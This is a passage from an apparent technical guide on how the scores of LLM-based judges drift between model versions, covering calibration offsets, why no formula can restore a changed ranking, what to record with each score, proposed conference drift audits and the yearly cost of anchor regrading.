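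With 10 essays, an offset achieved about three quarters of the improvement it achieved with 100. A linear map also stretches or compresses the scale, which helps if the judge spreads its scores too narrowly or too widely, but its 6-point advantage could be chance. Percentile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same percentile. It can fit almost any pattern, so it probably overfitted the 100 essays.

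Most of the error remained after every correction because the judges still disagreed with people about particular essays. The remaining error matters most at a pass mark. Before correction, with Nova Lite, the harshest of the inexpensive judges, 56% of all essays failed even though their human scores met the pass mark of 600. An offset based on 100 essays reduced these wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. The verdict was still wrong for 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass/fail decisions alone.

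In a safety evaluation, wrongly passing a reply may be much worse than wrongly failing one. A team that corrected a harsh safety judge in the same way could let more harmful replies through, even though the total number of mistakes fell. The team should choose its pass mark after calibration, weighing how harmful each kind of mistake is.

A single offset may also be wrong for both weak and strong work. On two of the four sets of English essays, all eleven judges were relatively harsher on the better essays. On another set, the typical judge was relatively harsher on the weaker ones. A team also should not reuse an offset after changing its rubric. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate marks with one overall mark, severity on the same Portuguese essays moved by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores.

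Calibration worked well for comparing cohorts. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, the average correction almost exactly cancelled the false 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A single calibration was typically off by about 7 points, which would rarely matter for a shift that large.

### Why no formula can restore a changed order

An offset or a linear map uses an item's old score to calculate what the new judge would have given it. This fails if the new judge gives different scores to two items with the same old score.

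Suppose the shop's old judge gives accuracy twice as much weight as completeness, and the new judge does the reverse:

| Answer | Accuracy | Completeness | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90 | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| G | 70 | 100 | 80 | 90 |

A formula that receives only the old score of 80 can't return 70 for one item and 90 for the other. The old judge lost the information that separates F from G when it combined accuracy and completeness into one number. Zhang and Yang prove the general point for judges that weigh several qualities in this way. Unless every weight changes by the same factor, a sufficiently varied set of items will contain pairs that the two versions rank in opposite orders, and no order-preserving correction can fix them all.

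In their data, a straight-line correction fitted to all the proposals removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores shifted, for both Qwen and Gemma. For Gemma, the unchanged old scores predicted the new ones more accurately than any conversion they tried.

The linear map was particularly bad for Gemma because the old version's anchor scores ran only from 6 to 8, which gave little information about the rest of the scale. The fitted line multiplied differences in the old scores by 2.5. On other proposals, it increased the average gap between the versions from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

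The remedy is to regrade the stored outputs with the new judge. A team with a tight budget can start with those near the cutoff. For Qwen, selecting by the old scores found 78% of the proposals that the new judge would have put in its top 30%. An order-preserving correction raised this to 83%, and a statistical model combining the old scores with 80 to 150 new grades raised it to 90–94%.

### A benchmark graded by two versions of Claude

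Benchmarks sometimes switch judges before every system has a score. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) ranked twenty models in an August 2026 update of Financial Touchstone, a benchmark of 2,967 questions about company annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 graded sixteen models, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the four evaluated last, using the same prompt.

To check the effect of the judge version, Spörer had other judges regrade 100 items. They agreed with the original grades 89% to 94% of the time, and Spörer concludes that the judge version did not drive the results. This is good evidence against a large problem, but agreement doesn't show whether one version was more lenient. If 6 to 11 of 100 verdicts differ and their direction is random, the net effect on accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points, so the check could easily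 have missed a shift of 3 points.

A shift that small could change the ranking. Kimi K2.6, graded by Opus 4.8, came third with 83.5%. GLM 5, graded by Opus 4.6, came fourth with 82.0%, and the human baseline was 82.8%. The change of judge is worth checking because the share of papers accepted in Guo's conference reviews fell from 82% to 54% between these two versions of Opus. The shift was probably much smaller in this ranking, since the judge compared each answer with a reference under detailed rules.

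The settings may have differed too. Spörer reports a temperature of 0 for Opus 4.6, but Anthropic's API rejects that setting for Opus 4.8. Spörer also acknowledges that judge behavior could partly explain why the last four models did unusually well when the search step found too little information.

A more direct check would have been for Opus 4.8 to also grade the stored answers of GLM 5 and Mistral 3, the models in fourth and fifth place. That would have taken 5,934 calls and put the scores for third, fourth and fifth place on the same scale.

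### What to store with each score

A later reader needs more than the judge's name to interpret a score. The shop's record might look like this:

| What to record | The shop's entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model ID sent and ID returned | claude-sonnet-4-6 in both cases | Identifies the version and may reveal a redirect |
| Provider, route and API version | Anthropic's API, called directly, with the API version | Shows whether a gateway could have altered requests |
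| Dates and times | December 1–2, 2026 | Lets readers check changelogs and reports of faults |
| Prompt, rubric and score-reading code | Stored files with version numbers | Separates the team's own changes from the provider's |
| Settings sent and defaults relied on | Temperature 0 sent, top-p left at its default | Shows which settings the provider could change |
| Calls per answer and their spread | Three calls, standard deviation 4 points | Shows which differences could be noise |
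| Graded outputs and full replies | All of them, including errors | Allows regrading and reveals empty replies |
| Anchor results | 86 from the old judge, 78 from this one | Connects the two scales |

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend storing an unchanging model ID with each run and treating a new version as a deliberate, documented change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) also recommends recording numerical precision, batch size and hardware. API users usually can't find these out, so they should record them as unknown.

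Spörer's published list of model IDs shows why such details help. The model called "Gemini 3 Pro" in the results was requested as gemini-3.1-pro-preview. DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 were separate runs of the same alias, deepseek-chat, and Spörer notes that the provider's logs can't confirm which version answered. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions through its developer's API but answered all of them through a third-party service. A judge could also fail on the same material because of the API route used.

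The model ID in each reply is worth saving, although it doesn't prove which version answered. The ID did reveal a redirect in the Gemini reply that developers posted in 2025. But Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, argues that replies don't show when a provider has replaced a model, and wants every reply to carry a record of the version.

Facchini tested whether language models favored some startup founders over others, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of four models tested in September 2025, only one was still available under the same ID and by the same route a year later. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of what it was. These models made investment decisions rather than grading AI outputs, but an old check of a judge can become outdated in the same ways.

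Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes rather than at fixed intervals. This works only if users learn of the change, and Facchini found that providers had missed their promised notice periods in both cases that could be checked. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends a new check after every known change and, during long studies, regular checks as well, such as once a quarter.

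A published score should also carry its date and judge version wherever it appears. *The Moving Target* (2026) recommends this for trust scores and says developers should not reuse them for a new model version without measuring again. The study didn't cover closed APIs, but the argument applies at least as strongly to them, since outsiders can't inspect what changed. The shop could write "80 out of 100, claude-sonnet-4-6, December 2026, about 88 on the previous judge's scale".

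### Should conferences require a drift audit?

A 2026 position paper, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, asks the International Conference on Machine Learning to require part of this record for papers whose main claims depend substantially on models served through an API. Authors would submit a "drift-audit artifact" containing a small set of test requests, a machine-readable record of the model and settings, and a script that anyone could run later to check for changes.

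The paper predicts that results would become easier to replicate and that researchers would find the cause of a failed replication sooner. A conference could test the second prediction by comparing how long researchers take to diagnose failed replications with and without the artifact.

For papers that use judges, the choice of tests matters more than their number. The proposal's examples check whether a model still follows a required format, calls tools correctly or refuses certain requests. A judge could pass all of these and still grade differently than before. In one check, Mistral Small 3.2 returned readable scores for all 252 proposals, but nearly all the scores were the same. A useful artifact for a judge therefore needs to include stored outputs and their original grades.

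Researchers who use a judge in a paper only need to document it and make a few hundred extra calls. Continuously monitoring many models is a larger task, and cost is a reasonable objection to it. Chauvin and colleagues argue that earlier audit methods were too expensive for such monitoring, so they developed their one-token test.

The extra work may be a bigger burden than the API bill. Authors have to prepare the files, reviewers have to check them, and someone has to run the script after publication. The script also stops testing the original judge once the provider retires the model or redirects its name. Stored outputs and replies remain useful after that, so a conference that wants only a minimal rule should require those first.

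Providers could reduce the work by giving changes in behavior their own version numbers and publishing machine-readable changelogs, as the position paper recommends. A team's software could then regrade the anchors whenever an entry appeared. Conferences can't force providers to do this, but they can ask authors to report information that providers already return.

### What a modest routine costs

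The shop could regrade 100 anchors once a week, which takes 5,200 calls a year. Two changes of judge, each with 100 answers graded three times by both versions, add 1,200. The estimate below assumes that each of these 6,400 calls uses 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and that the old and new judges cost the same. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI:

| Judge | Price per million tokens, input and output | Yearly cost |
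|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $2.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $102 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $256 |

If the shop grades 1,000 live answers a week, the routine adds about 12% to its grading calls. A single 192-call audit with Opus 5.5 would cost about $3.

Reasoning can raise these figures considerably. If Opus 5.5 used 3,000 output tokens per call instead of 500, the yearly cost would be about $422. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and Anthropic's price list, both companies charge half price for batch requests, which are queued instead of answered immediately. But the shop should send anchors the same way it sends live answers, so it should use the discount only if it also grades live answers in batches.

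Human scoring will usually cost more than the API calls. If two people each spend three minutes on each of 100 anchors, the scoring takes ten hours in total, or $400 at $40 an hour. The shop can skip human scoring if it only wants to connect the new judge's scores to the old judge's.
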